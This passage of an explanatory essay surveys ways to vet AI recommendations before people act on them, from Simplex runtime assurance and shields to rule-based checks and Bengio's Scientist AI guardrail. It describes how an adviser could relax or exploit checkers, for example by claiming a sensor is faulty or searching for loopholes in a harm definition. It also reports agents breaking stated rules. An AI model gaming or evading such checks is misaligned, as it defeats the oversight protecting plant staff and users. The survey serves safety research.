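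Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants nobody to build AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and capability, at least until it can be done safely. He argues that the danger comes from combining all three (Aguirre, 2025). His essay *Keep The Future Human* gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. He considers systems with two of the properties riskier, but thinks they may be manageable with a lot of effort.

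Aguirre argues that people could still get much of the benefit from *composite systems*, in which several AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can follow. Some components may be black boxes, but none comes close to AGI. Only the whole system is both very general and very capable. He credits the idea of modular AI to Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* and to Dalrymple, among others.

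In Aguirre's scheme, people take part throughout and make the important decisions. Any component that acts on its own needs a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee must include a number, such as the probability of a particular failure, and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures like the average time between failures. For short programs and simple properties, such as whether a person can switch the program off, a mathematical proof can provide the reason, and Aguirre expects AI to make longer proofs practical. This is a higher standard than a bare verdict of "approve", which doesn't include the checker's error rate.

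Composite systems may take more engineering than a single huge neural network, and their components have to communicate in ways that people can understand, even when another code would be more efficient. Aguirre responds by proposing a cap on the computing power that developers may use, which would make the single huge network less practical. His proposal therefore depends on regulation, unlike Drexler's and Barstad's.

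It is also unclear how much safety comes from keeping the components small. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that there may be no natural distinction between one AGI spread over many computers and a collection of many AIs. If that is right, the connections between the components matter as much as the components do. Aguirre notes in a footnote that driving a car is nominally a narrow task, and that fairly small AI systems can do it quite reliably, but that reaching the reliability safety requires takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Some checkers will face the same problem. A checker that judges only whether a plan would endanger the plant's staff would still have to detect a great many kinds of danger.

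### Weaker, or only separate?

The table compares the five main proposals.

| Proposal | Who recommends | Who checks | Who decides | What is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's chain | The most capable AI, which predicts the results of different moral systems | That AI itself and a chain of less capable AIs | People | Only ability, since each AI is less capable than the next one up |
| Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services | Services that plan and design | Services that test, with models that predict human approval | People, who set the goals | The task of each service |
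| Drexler's open agency | Several generative models | Separate critics, which may be just as capable | People | The role, with its specified inputs and actions |
| Barstad's specialist programs | An untrusted AGI, which writes the programs | People, tests, independent versions and programs already verified | People | The subject and abilities of each program |
| Aguirre's composite systems | Components that fall well short of AGI | Other components, ordinary software and people | People | Every component, in autonomy, generality or capability |

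People make the final choice in all five. An approval gate gives the checkers more power, since people may step in only when a case escalates. That relieves people of vetting they often do badly, but makes more depend on the checkers.

The proposals disagree most about whether a checker has to be weaker than the system it checks. Armstrong and Barstad both start from something that people can understand, and Aguirre wants every component to stay well below AGI. A weak checker, such as the reactor's limits checker, has the advantage that people can find out exactly what it does. But the limits checker will approve 339 K even when the real problem is a leaking valve, because it has no information about valves.

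Drexler requires only that the checker be separate. A highly capable critic might raise the possibility that a leak caused the fall in conversion and recommend an inspection before anyone changes the temperature. Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose for estimating the chance of harm, would also be a highly capable checker. Systems in separate roles can still make correlated errors. Drexler asks for diverse, independent critics, but he also allows one model to fill every role.

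A gate can use both a limits checker and a capable critic. If both must approve, the critic can block more recommendations but cannot let through anything the limits checker has rejected, so its mistakes can add false alarms but not false approvals. This protection disappears if the critic also reviews escalated cases and can overrule the limits checker, or if engineers come to rely on the critic and relax the limits.

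## How can rules, simulations and proofs check a recommendation?

Engineers were putting simple checkers in charge of complex components long before anyone proposed doing this for AI advice. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to get morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe however often they press the button. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) uses this example to introduce a general method he calls "using simplicity to control complexity".

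His simplest example is sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They run the fast one, but allow it only to rearrange the items, never to add, delete or change any. A small verified program then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting. The final list is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program and sorts by hand.

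### Could the plant still recover?

A quick test can confirm that a list is sorted, but not that heating a reactor is the right decision. Sha's *Simplex architecture* therefore applies a weaker test. It pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one. Before executing a command from the complex controller, it checks whether the simple one could still handle the system afterwards. If the simple one might not be able to, the command is rejected. Otherwise the command is executed without proof that it is the right decision.

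Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that these older laws could handle. Some fallbacks are even simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in the aircraft safety system Auto GCAS as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

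*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the definitions behind the test. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. It is *recoverable* if the trusted controller, taking over from there, can keep the system safe from then on. Let x be the plant's current state, u the recommended command, w a disturbance such as a change in the feed, and f(x, u, w) the state that follows. If R is the set of recoverable states, the gate may approve u only if

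f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every disturbance w that could occur.

Physical systems have inertia, so a state can be admissible even when it is too late to prevent a breach. Suppose the fallback for the reactor whose interlock trips at 348 K is to cut the heating, after which the temperature keeps rising at its current rate for two more minutes (the figures are invented). If the temperature is T kelvin and rising by r kelvin a minute, then, ignoring other limits, the reactor is recoverable as long as T + 2r is below 348.

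Suppose the reactor is at 342 K, rising by 2.5 K a minute, and the adviser recommends one more minute of heating. That would bring it to 344.5 K, which is still admissible. But if the operators then cut the heating, the temperature would still climb another 5 K to 349.5 K, so the gate has to reject the recommendation. From 340 K, rising by 1.5 K a minute, the same recommendation leads to 344.5 K at worst, which leaves room for a disturbance of 3 K.

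An ordinary simulation projects what will happen if the recommendation works as intended. The Simplex test covers the case where it doesn't and the operators have to abandon the recommendation halfway. A gate that vets recommendations for a plant should run both.

R, the set of states from which the fallback can recover, is hard to find. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe this set. A common shortcut is to shrink R by a margin based on how fast the system can change and how often the checker runs. A wider margin makes false approvals less likely but produces more false alarms.

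*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the fallback controller need not be trustworthy. The fallback controller takes the proposed command and adds further commands that should leave the system somewhere it can safely stay, such as a car parked at the roadside. A decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if every state along the way is admissible. The module also stores the last sequence it accepted, which the system follows if the next one fails the check or takes too long to check.

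A short proof shows that this is safe: the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. In a simulation of fifteen F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone steered two of them into a collision. When the decision module checked the same kind of control, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module that rejected every new command would also satisfy this proof. They therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the module never rejects the main controller's commands if those commands are all recoverable and the fallback and decision module recognise every safe plan.

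An approval gate could copy the Simplex design by requiring the adviser to attach a fallback plan to each recommendation, and approving the two together. But the proof assumes an accurate model of the system and a safe state to stop in, and much of the advice people want from a general AI comes with neither. Simplex therefore helps least with irreversible decisions, even though vetting matters most for them. For example, a company that has published its customers' data can't undo the release by switching to a fallback plan.

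### Checkers on the road

In self-driving vehicles, the same idea is called *doer/checker*. The doer plans the route and the manoeuvres, and the checker can block them. Koopman, Kane and Black observe in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019) that a simple checker is usually stricter than it needs to be. For example, it may keep a wide buffer around obstacles to simplify the calculation, and then refuse to let the car into an alley only slightly wider than the car.

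Designers who find this frustrating may let the doer override the checker when the doer is confident that a manoeuvre is safe. Koopman and colleagues warn against this, because a faulty doer can then declare anything safe. They recommend asking whether a malicious doer that knew every detail of the design could cause an accident. If it could, the doer needs the same rigorous engineering as the checker. In an approval gate, any statement from the adviser that can relax a check, such as a claim that a sensor is faulty and its reading should be ignored, is an override of this kind. A hazard that no checker covers creates the same problem, because the gate then relies on the adviser to avoid it.

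*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the checker as a classifier that should intervene exactly when continuing would break a stated safety condition. The checker's errors are hard to measure because, once it intervenes, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. One solution is to record simulated drives without the checker and then replay them with it switched on. An approval gate has the same problem. If it blocks a recommendation to heat a plant's reactor to 344 K, the operators never find out whether the rejection was a false alarm.

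A car's checker also has to interpret its sensor data. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional checker can have only two of three desirable properties: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing accidents in a wide range of normal conditions. In snow, for instance, a laser scanner picks up snowflakes as well as obstacles. A checker that ignores scattered nearby points may miss a motorcycle, and one that reacts to them will brake on an empty road. Telling snowflakes from obstacles takes complex software that is hard to verify.

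They solve this by making the driving software supply the evidence. It filters out the snow and gives the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of laser readings, digitally signed by the sensor. The checker checks that every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance, and that the readings cover the lane ahead too densely for an obstacle above a certain size to fit between them. The driving software can choose which readings to submit but can't forge them. If it leaves out the readings that hit an obstacle, the checker finds a gap.

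The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates despite the confetti. When they altered the driving software so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the checker rejected its certificates. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificates, and the researchers proved it correct by hand.

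This is a promising way to deal with advisers that select their evidence. If the certificate for a temperature change had to include a signed reading from every valve around the reactor, an adviser could not leave out the leaking one. But someone must be able to say beforehand what evidence would be enough, and that evidence must be easier to check than to find, which isn't true of every problem. The checker can also prove only what its readings show, and Jackson and colleagues admit that their checker can't tell a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

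### Shields

*Shielding* applies a similar check to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A rule might state that a water tank never holds less than a litre, or that a valve stays open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. The method combines the rules with a simplified model of the environment and treats the result as a game between the system and its environment, which the system loses if it breaks a rule. The shield is a strategy for never losing. It blocks an action only if the environment could then force the system to break a rule.

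A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so the shield must rule out every state in which braking would come too late. A computer can work out these unrecoverable states in advance if the simplified model of the environment is small enough. The model can be crude, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

A shield can go before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. An adviser could receive the permitted temperature range before making a recommendation, which would prevent some rejections. Replacing its recommendation with a safe one would be riskier, because the reasons it gave might not apply to the replacement. A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works in either position, so the shield can be far simpler than the learner.

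### Tests on industrial and financial advice

ADMITBench, a framework by Misra and colleagues for judging industrial advice, applies these ideas in five successive tests, none of which uses a language model as a judge. The first checks that the recommendation is complete and in the right form. The second checks that its evidence is valid and recent, and the third that it shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action. The fourth covers authority, procedure and reversibility, and the fifth predicts the physical consequences over a period that the adviser can't shorten.

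A recommendation that fails any of the five tests receives no score, because a score of zero would still place it in the ranking. Those that pass all five receive a weighted score, in which physical consequences count for 30 per cent. An adviser can also pass by recommending that someone verify a reading, hold the plant steady or escalate. In one case about a distillation column, the adviser lacks the authority to act, and escalation is the only acceptable answer. An adviser that has misunderstood the fault can therefore still give acceptable advice by recommending caution.

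The August 2026 release contains rules for two kinds of plant, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, but no results from any model, so it shows how to write such checks but not how often AI advice would pass them. Misra and colleagues next want to add the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant. If they can do this without changing the shared part of the program, that will be good evidence that the framework could work for other plants.

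Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, did test models. In their scenarios a broker charges $2.50 for every $1,000 of an order, or part of $1,000, so an order of a dollars costs

fee(a) = ⌈a / 1,000⌉ × $2.50

where the brackets mean "round up". A single order of $900 costs $2.50, but two orders of $450 cost $5. The checker rejects orders that someone has split at extra cost, orders under $250 (for which the fee would exceed 1 per cent), overspending, shares that aren't on the permitted list, and claims that cite facts missing from the scenario.

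The researchers gave 24 difficult scenarios to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, two of the leading models at the time, and ran each scenario three times with each of three prompts. The table shows the share of recommendations that passed every check.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The bare task | 60% | 53% |
| The task and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The task and the fee arithmetic, already worked out | 100% | 99% |

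Telling the models the rules hardly helped, but doing the arithmetic for them removed almost every failure. All of GPT-5.5's failures on the bare task were arithmetic errors that ordinary code could catch. Opus 4.8 failed mostly by giving no amounts, which it did in 30 of its 72 runs. Those answers make it less useful as an adviser, but they contained nothing harmful for a gate to approve.

The study also shows why a checker shouldn't just compare a recommendation with a trusted answer. The researchers ran artificial advisers with built-in faults across 120 further scenarios. One chose nearly the same shares as the reference portfolio, with an average overlap of 94 per cent, but it split its orders badly, and only 58 per cent of its recommendations were valid.

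A valid order can still be a bad investment. The checker would approve a $900 order for shares in a failing company if that company were on the permitted list. Barbieri and colleagues do not claim to pick good shares. In a historical test, their own reference portfolio grew by 20.7 per cent a year, less than the 22.8 per cent from putting equal amounts into the same shares.

### How much can fixed rules cover?

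Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how many of the rules that AI agents should follow could be enforced by ordinary code. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security. Of these, 61 per cent contained no rules, and 24 per cent had only vague goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests, with no definition of "unsafe". Only 9 per cent contained requirements that anyone could verify.

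The researchers then studied three agents, each working in a single field. Two came with written rules. For the third, a medical-records assistant, they had language models generate a policy, so its rules may differ from those a hospital would choose. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 per cent. Simple checks were enough for 95 per cent of those 93, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

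They also ran the agents with and without the checks. Without the checks, the agents often broke the rules, even though the rules were in their prompts. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks.

| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce | Tasks that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% and 70% |
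| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% and 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% and 67% |

An older model, GPT-4o, broke the airline's rules in 52 per cent of tasks. When users tried to trick the medical assistant, GPT-5 broke a rule in 62 to 78 per cent of tasks, depending on its tools. With the checks in place, violations of the enforceable rules fell to zero because the code blocks them.

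The checks didn't make the agents less useful. The small gain for GPT-5 on airline bookings could be chance, but the gains for the other two agents are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from the error message why its action failed, then tries a safer one. This is encouraging for approval gates because an adviser could revise its recommendation in the same way.

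Code couldn't enforce the other 26 per cent of requirements, which concerned the agent's tone, unsupported claims, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. The airline, for instance, didn't want its agent to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asked for it. Code could block compensation unless the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets nothing. Learned guardrails, which are AI models that judge what other models do, can handle some of these cases, but they offer no guarantee.

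Rules can check part of a requirement about evidence. In the designs that Handschuh and colleagues catalogue, a program can confirm that a passage the model quotes occurs in the source document, but not that the passage supports the model's conclusion. Their guide also includes cases in which a language model alone did as well as, or better than, a model combined with rules, so adding rules isn't always worthwhile.

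The 74 per cent figure is a share of the rules someone had written down, so it is a poor guide to the share of possible harms. It also comes from agents with narrow jobs. Among the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, Hong and colleagues found none with verifiable rules that applied to every task. For a general adviser, it therefore makes sense to attach the rules to the system that a recommendation would change. For example, the airline's booking system can enforce the rule against cancelling a flight that has already taken off, whoever proposes the cancellation. Advice on a company's strategy has no comparable system that could enforce rules.

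### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plans would replace these separate checks with a mathematical guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the reactor example, the heat simulation is a small world model and the table of limits is a small specification.

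David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had already sketched a system of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It separates four tasks: learning about the world, finding out what people want, planning, and acting. He later noted that his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research agency ARIA, had largely replaced this draft, though he still regards the programme as an example of the architecture.

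AI systems would help write the world model, but people would have to understand it as well as they understand existing science. No single model of the world is exact, so davidad wants a set of models and a plan that is very likely to work in all of them. For the reactor, the set might include models with fresh and aged catalysts and with strong and weak cooling. A proposed change fails if the temperature reaches 348 K in even one model.

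The check then depends on which models are in the set. A set that is too small may leave out what is really happening, such as the leaking valve, but if the set is too large, no useful plan will work in every model. A commenter who summarised the proposal thought that choosing the models was much of the difficulty, and that a small working example ought to be possible if the idea is sound. Another called the proposal far too ambitious and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. That seems right, and a single reactor is a sensible size for a first attempt.

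One objection to the specification is that people have no formal account of what they want and are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so they might as well rely on their informal judgement directly. davidad replies that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that the specification needn't capture everything people value. Like laws, it only has to rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a basic minimum of good ones. On length, he points out that people have reviewed all of Google's code, which runs to billions of lines.

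The comparison with laws also shows a weakness of verifiers. A verifier can only apply the text of its rules, whereas a judge can consider what a law was for when a case arises that lawmakers didn't foresee.

The verifier is the most convincing part because a powerful, untrusted AI can speed up the search for a proof but can't make a false one pass. Critics object that finding a plan good enough to prove safe may be as hard as building an aligned general AI. They add that a powerful search will exploit any flaw in the statement it has to prove.

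davidad expects that if one of his assumptions is wrong, people will find out before they deploy anything, and the result will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible for the verifier, because without a proof nothing goes ahead. It is much less plausible for the world model. If no model in the set contains a leaking valve, the proof goes through as usual and nothing warns the operators.

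### What a proof leaves to people

Proofs in pure mathematics are the strongest case for simple checkers because they need no model of the physical world. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. It breaks every proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how clever they were. Experts can examine the kernel, and programmers have written independent versions of it.

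Engineers can prove software correct in a similar way, but doing so has taken a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines whose proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. If AI makes long proofs practical, as Aguirre expects, engineers could verify checkers far more complicated than the 32-line one in the model car.

A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Someone who relies on a checked theorem doesn't need to read its proof, but still has to trust the definitions. A mistake in one definition would change what the theorem means, and the checker would still accept any valid proof of it.

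A valid proof can still mislead. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a controller never lets the reactor exceed 348 K. She defines the safety margin as 348 − T and asks for a proof that it is never below zero. If she has declared T to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a one-line proof, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. In Lean, 348 − 400 equals 0, so the theorem holds even when the reactor is at 400 K.

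Mistakes like this are easy to fix once someone notices them, but omissions are harder to find because the knowledge that belongs in a plant's specification is scattered. Vyas and colleagues list piping diagrams, tables of causes and effects, interlock lists, operating limits, maintenance records and physical models among the documents they would have to combine. Some requirements also take expertise to write down. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical requirements that code could have enforced, because they lacked the clinical knowledge to fill in details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

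davidad proposes using AI systems to find gaps in the specification by searching for courses of events that satisfy it but that people would probably reject. For the reactor, such a system might find a plan that holds the temperature at 339 K while the feed runs out. This plan would pass the limits checker, but an engineer would see at once that the specification also needs a rule about the feed.

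## How can a checker estimate the chance of harm?

An engineer can object to a plan that would let a reactor's feed run out even if no rule forbids it, because she can predict the result. A checker could similarly estimate the probability that a recommendation leads to harm and reject it if that probability is too high. People would still have to say what counts as harm, but they wouldn't have to foresee every way of causing it.

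*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al.) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that could explain the available evidence, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If an operator asks how likely the reactor is to overheat at a target of 339 K, the inference machine might answer 0.02. It keeps no memory between questions, and its developers never reward it for what happens after it answers.

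Most of the text the checker would learn from comes from people who may be mistaken or lying, so its developers would record claims differently from facts. A direct measurement counts as a fact. But if an engineer blames an aged catalyst in a report, the training data record only that the engineer wrote this, and the checker has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. This would be very useful in an approval gate, because an adviser's eloquent case for heating the reactor would count only as something the adviser wrote. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for sorting text this way, but does not provide a finished program to do it.

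Scientist AI would have extremely broad knowledge. The 2025 proposal requires it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a more capable AI could get around it too easily. It would be narrow only in that it has no goals and can output little besides probabilities.

### Weighing rival theories

Scientist AI would give every theory a weight that depends on how well the theory fits the evidence and how short it is. The proposal contains no equations, but in symbols the weight of a theory T, given evidence D, is

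P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

so each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its weight. The chance that an action a causes harm H is then the average over all theories, counting each according to its weight:

P(H | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(H | a, T)

The gate approves the action only if this probability is below a threshold θ.

Suppose conversion in the reactor has fallen, and the adviser recommends raising the target temperature to 339 K. The catalyst may have aged, or a valve may be leaking. If the leak theory takes three more bits to state, it starts with an eighth of the catalyst theory's weight. If the plant's readings are twice as probable with a leak as with an aged catalyst, the ratio of catalyst to leak becomes 8 to 2. These numbers and the chances of harm below are invented.

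| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm at 339 K |
|---|---|---|
| The catalyst has aged | 80% | 0.1% |
| A valve is leaking | 20% | 4% |

The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.88%, so a gate with a 1% threshold approves the change. A stricter gate would use the worse of the two estimates, 4%, and reject it. A checker that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Bengio's team wants to avoid this overconfidence. Ordinary training allows it because a neural network can fit its data equally well by settling on any one of several good explanations.

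The average also responds to new evidence. If a flow meter now gives a reading that is five times as probable with a leak as without one, the weights change to about 44 and 56 per cent, the average rises to 2.3 per cent, and the gate rejects the change. The cautious estimate stays at 4 per cent. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the weights, which may be wrong. But someone can always think of a theory in which the plant explodes, so the cautious estimate needs a limit on which theories count.

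As with davidad's set of models, neither method helps if the world model leaves out the leak. The proposal compares searching for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, which can miss a whole mountain. It suggests giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. That should help with chemistry, but not with facts about this particular valve, which aren't in any textbook.

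### Choosing the threshold

Bengio's team lets people set the threshold according to their tolerance for risk. A simple way to set it is to compare the gain from a recommendation with the cost of an accident. If the temperature change is worth $20,000 and an accident would cost $2 million, the gain equals the expected loss when the chance of an accident is 1 per cent. If the accident would cost $20 billion, they are equal when the chance is one in a million.

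At such a low threshold, averaging is nearly as strict as the cautious method. A theory that predicts disaster with certainty would block the recommendation even if its weight were only two in a million.

The 2026 version of the rule compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the system gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working. It then estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the user receives no prediction.

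If p₁ is the chance of harm after releasing the answer and p₀ the chance after withholding it, the system releases the answer only if

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] < α

The left side is the increase in the *log-odds* of harm. Setting α at 0.69 would block any answer that at least doubled the odds. Danger that already exists doesn't count against a recommendation under this rule. However, the rule treats a rise from one in a million to two in a million like a rise from 10 to 18 per cent, so people may still want a limit on the absolute risk.

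Bengio and colleagues point out that the rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option. That is often false in a failing plant. They also warn that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If fifty answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds of harm would end up about 148 times as high. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

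### Unlikely premises, vague policies and escalation

A recommendation may rest on a premise that is almost certainly false. For example, an adviser might recommend full heating on the premise that the reactor can't exceed 340 K however much anyone heats it. The probability of harm given a premise X is the probability of harm and X together, divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and no answer is more correct than any other. Scientist AI would reject questions with impossible premises, and could also reject those whose premises have a probability below a small threshold, especially if harm could result.

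This rule shouldn't prevent help in a real emergency. Two pumps rarely fail in the same minute, but once the plant's instruments show that they have, the premise that both failed is likely given that evidence. The rule mainly catches premises for which the adviser is the only source.

Policies can be ambiguous as well. Suppose a plant's policy is to stay within "the normal temperature range". This could mean the permitted range of 325 to 340 K, or the few degrees around 336 K where the plant usually runs. A recommended target of 339 K satisfies the first reading but may violate the second. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the recommendation violates at least one plausible reading, and reject it if that probability is too high. This is closer to the cautious method than to the average. Each additional plausible reading can cause more false alarms, but the plant's managers can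 prevent this by clarifying the policy.

The estimates will also be uncertain, because a neural network can only approximate the calculation. The 0.88 per cent in the example might come with a range of 0.4 to 2 per cent, which includes the threshold. The 2025 proposal recommends a stricter threshold in such cases. It also allows the system to refer ambiguous or risky cases to people, or to hand the task to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within tighter limits. In an approval gate, a range that includes the threshold would be a good reason to return "cannot judge". The person who received the case could then have someone inspect the valve. If the valve was sound, the estimate would fall to 0.1 per cent under either method.

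### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports C$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. This matches the 2025 plan to adapt existing language models first and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

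By late 2026 LawZero had published a good deal of theory but apparently no figures on how often its guardrail catches harmful actions or blocks sound ones. The 2026 paper leaves experiments to future work. The one experiment on LawZero's research page tested whether open language models could identify which sentence they had been processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result may help researchers find out whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test a checker.

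Critics also doubt that Scientist AI will work so well in practice, and worry that it will arrive too late because the leading companies are advancing quickly. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages.

### Would it stay free of goals?

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. An AI that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs "moves", even though nothing inside it has changed.

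The paper partly concedes this, accepting that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then carrying out the answers. The 2026 design puts any such goal-seeking in separate code that people can audit, and the claim is only that the predictor itself doesn't favour one outcome over another. That is nearly enough for a checker, because a checker doesn't propose actions. But if the adviser keeps revising a plan until it passes, the checker's mistakes will affect which plan gets through.

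A predictor might also learn during training to make its predictions come true, for example by forecasting a bank run and so causing one. To avoid rewarding this, its developers would score it only against a fixed set of data, which its predictions can't change.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of this is at most C × R. They group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

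They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to pass 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

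Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It assumes that mistakes are independent, which their theorem doesn't. The assumption matters a great deal because a predictor that couldn't recognise gradual manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. The argument gives a reason to think this kind of training is safer than rewarding a model for people's approval, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that an engineer could use.

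LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case also doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. For many gates, these are the failures that matter most. A single false approval could wreck a reactor, even if the checker had no goals.

### Who defines harm?

The system's designers have to describe the harm they want to avoid. They can use ordinary language, but Bengio and colleagues call the choice of definition a very difficult question and don't try to settle it. They admit that a definition that could withstand a powerful search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI.

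They reply that the definition doesn't need to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and isn't used to reward the predictor. The predictor therefore has no incentive to look for loopholes. This is a good answer for a predictor used alone, but a weaker one for an approval gate, because the adviser may look for loopholes. Considering several readings of a policy helps with vague words but not with omissions. If the designers list injuries and damaged equipment but forget damage to the river beside the plant, no reading of "injury" will cover it.

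### Testing estimates of rare disasters

A threshold is useful only if the checker's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often harm occurs. If a calibrated checker gives many recommendations a 10 per cent chance of harm, about one in ten would do harm if people followed them. Researchers can test this for common events by collecting a few hundred such cases and counting how many led to harm.

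Disasters are too rare for a checker to estimate their chance by counting past cases. If people follow n recommendations and none does harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. They would therefore need about 300 harmless cases to support a claim that the risk is below 1 per cent, and about three million to support a claim that it is below one in a million. Those cases would also have to resemble future ones, which is hard to ensure when the general AI systems giving the advice keep changing. Blocked recommendations add no evidence, because nobody sees whether they would have done harm.

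Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer, proposing that testers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but not prove it. They also argue that more computing power brings the estimates closer to the ideal ones for the available data. Even ideal estimates can be wrong about the world if the data contain too little about a hazard, which they treat as a separate question. In a plant, engineers could at least test the checker on milder events that happen more often, such as temperatures a few degrees above the target. Good results would be encouraging, but a checker that predicts small overshoots well may still misjudge the chance of an explosion.

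### Guard models

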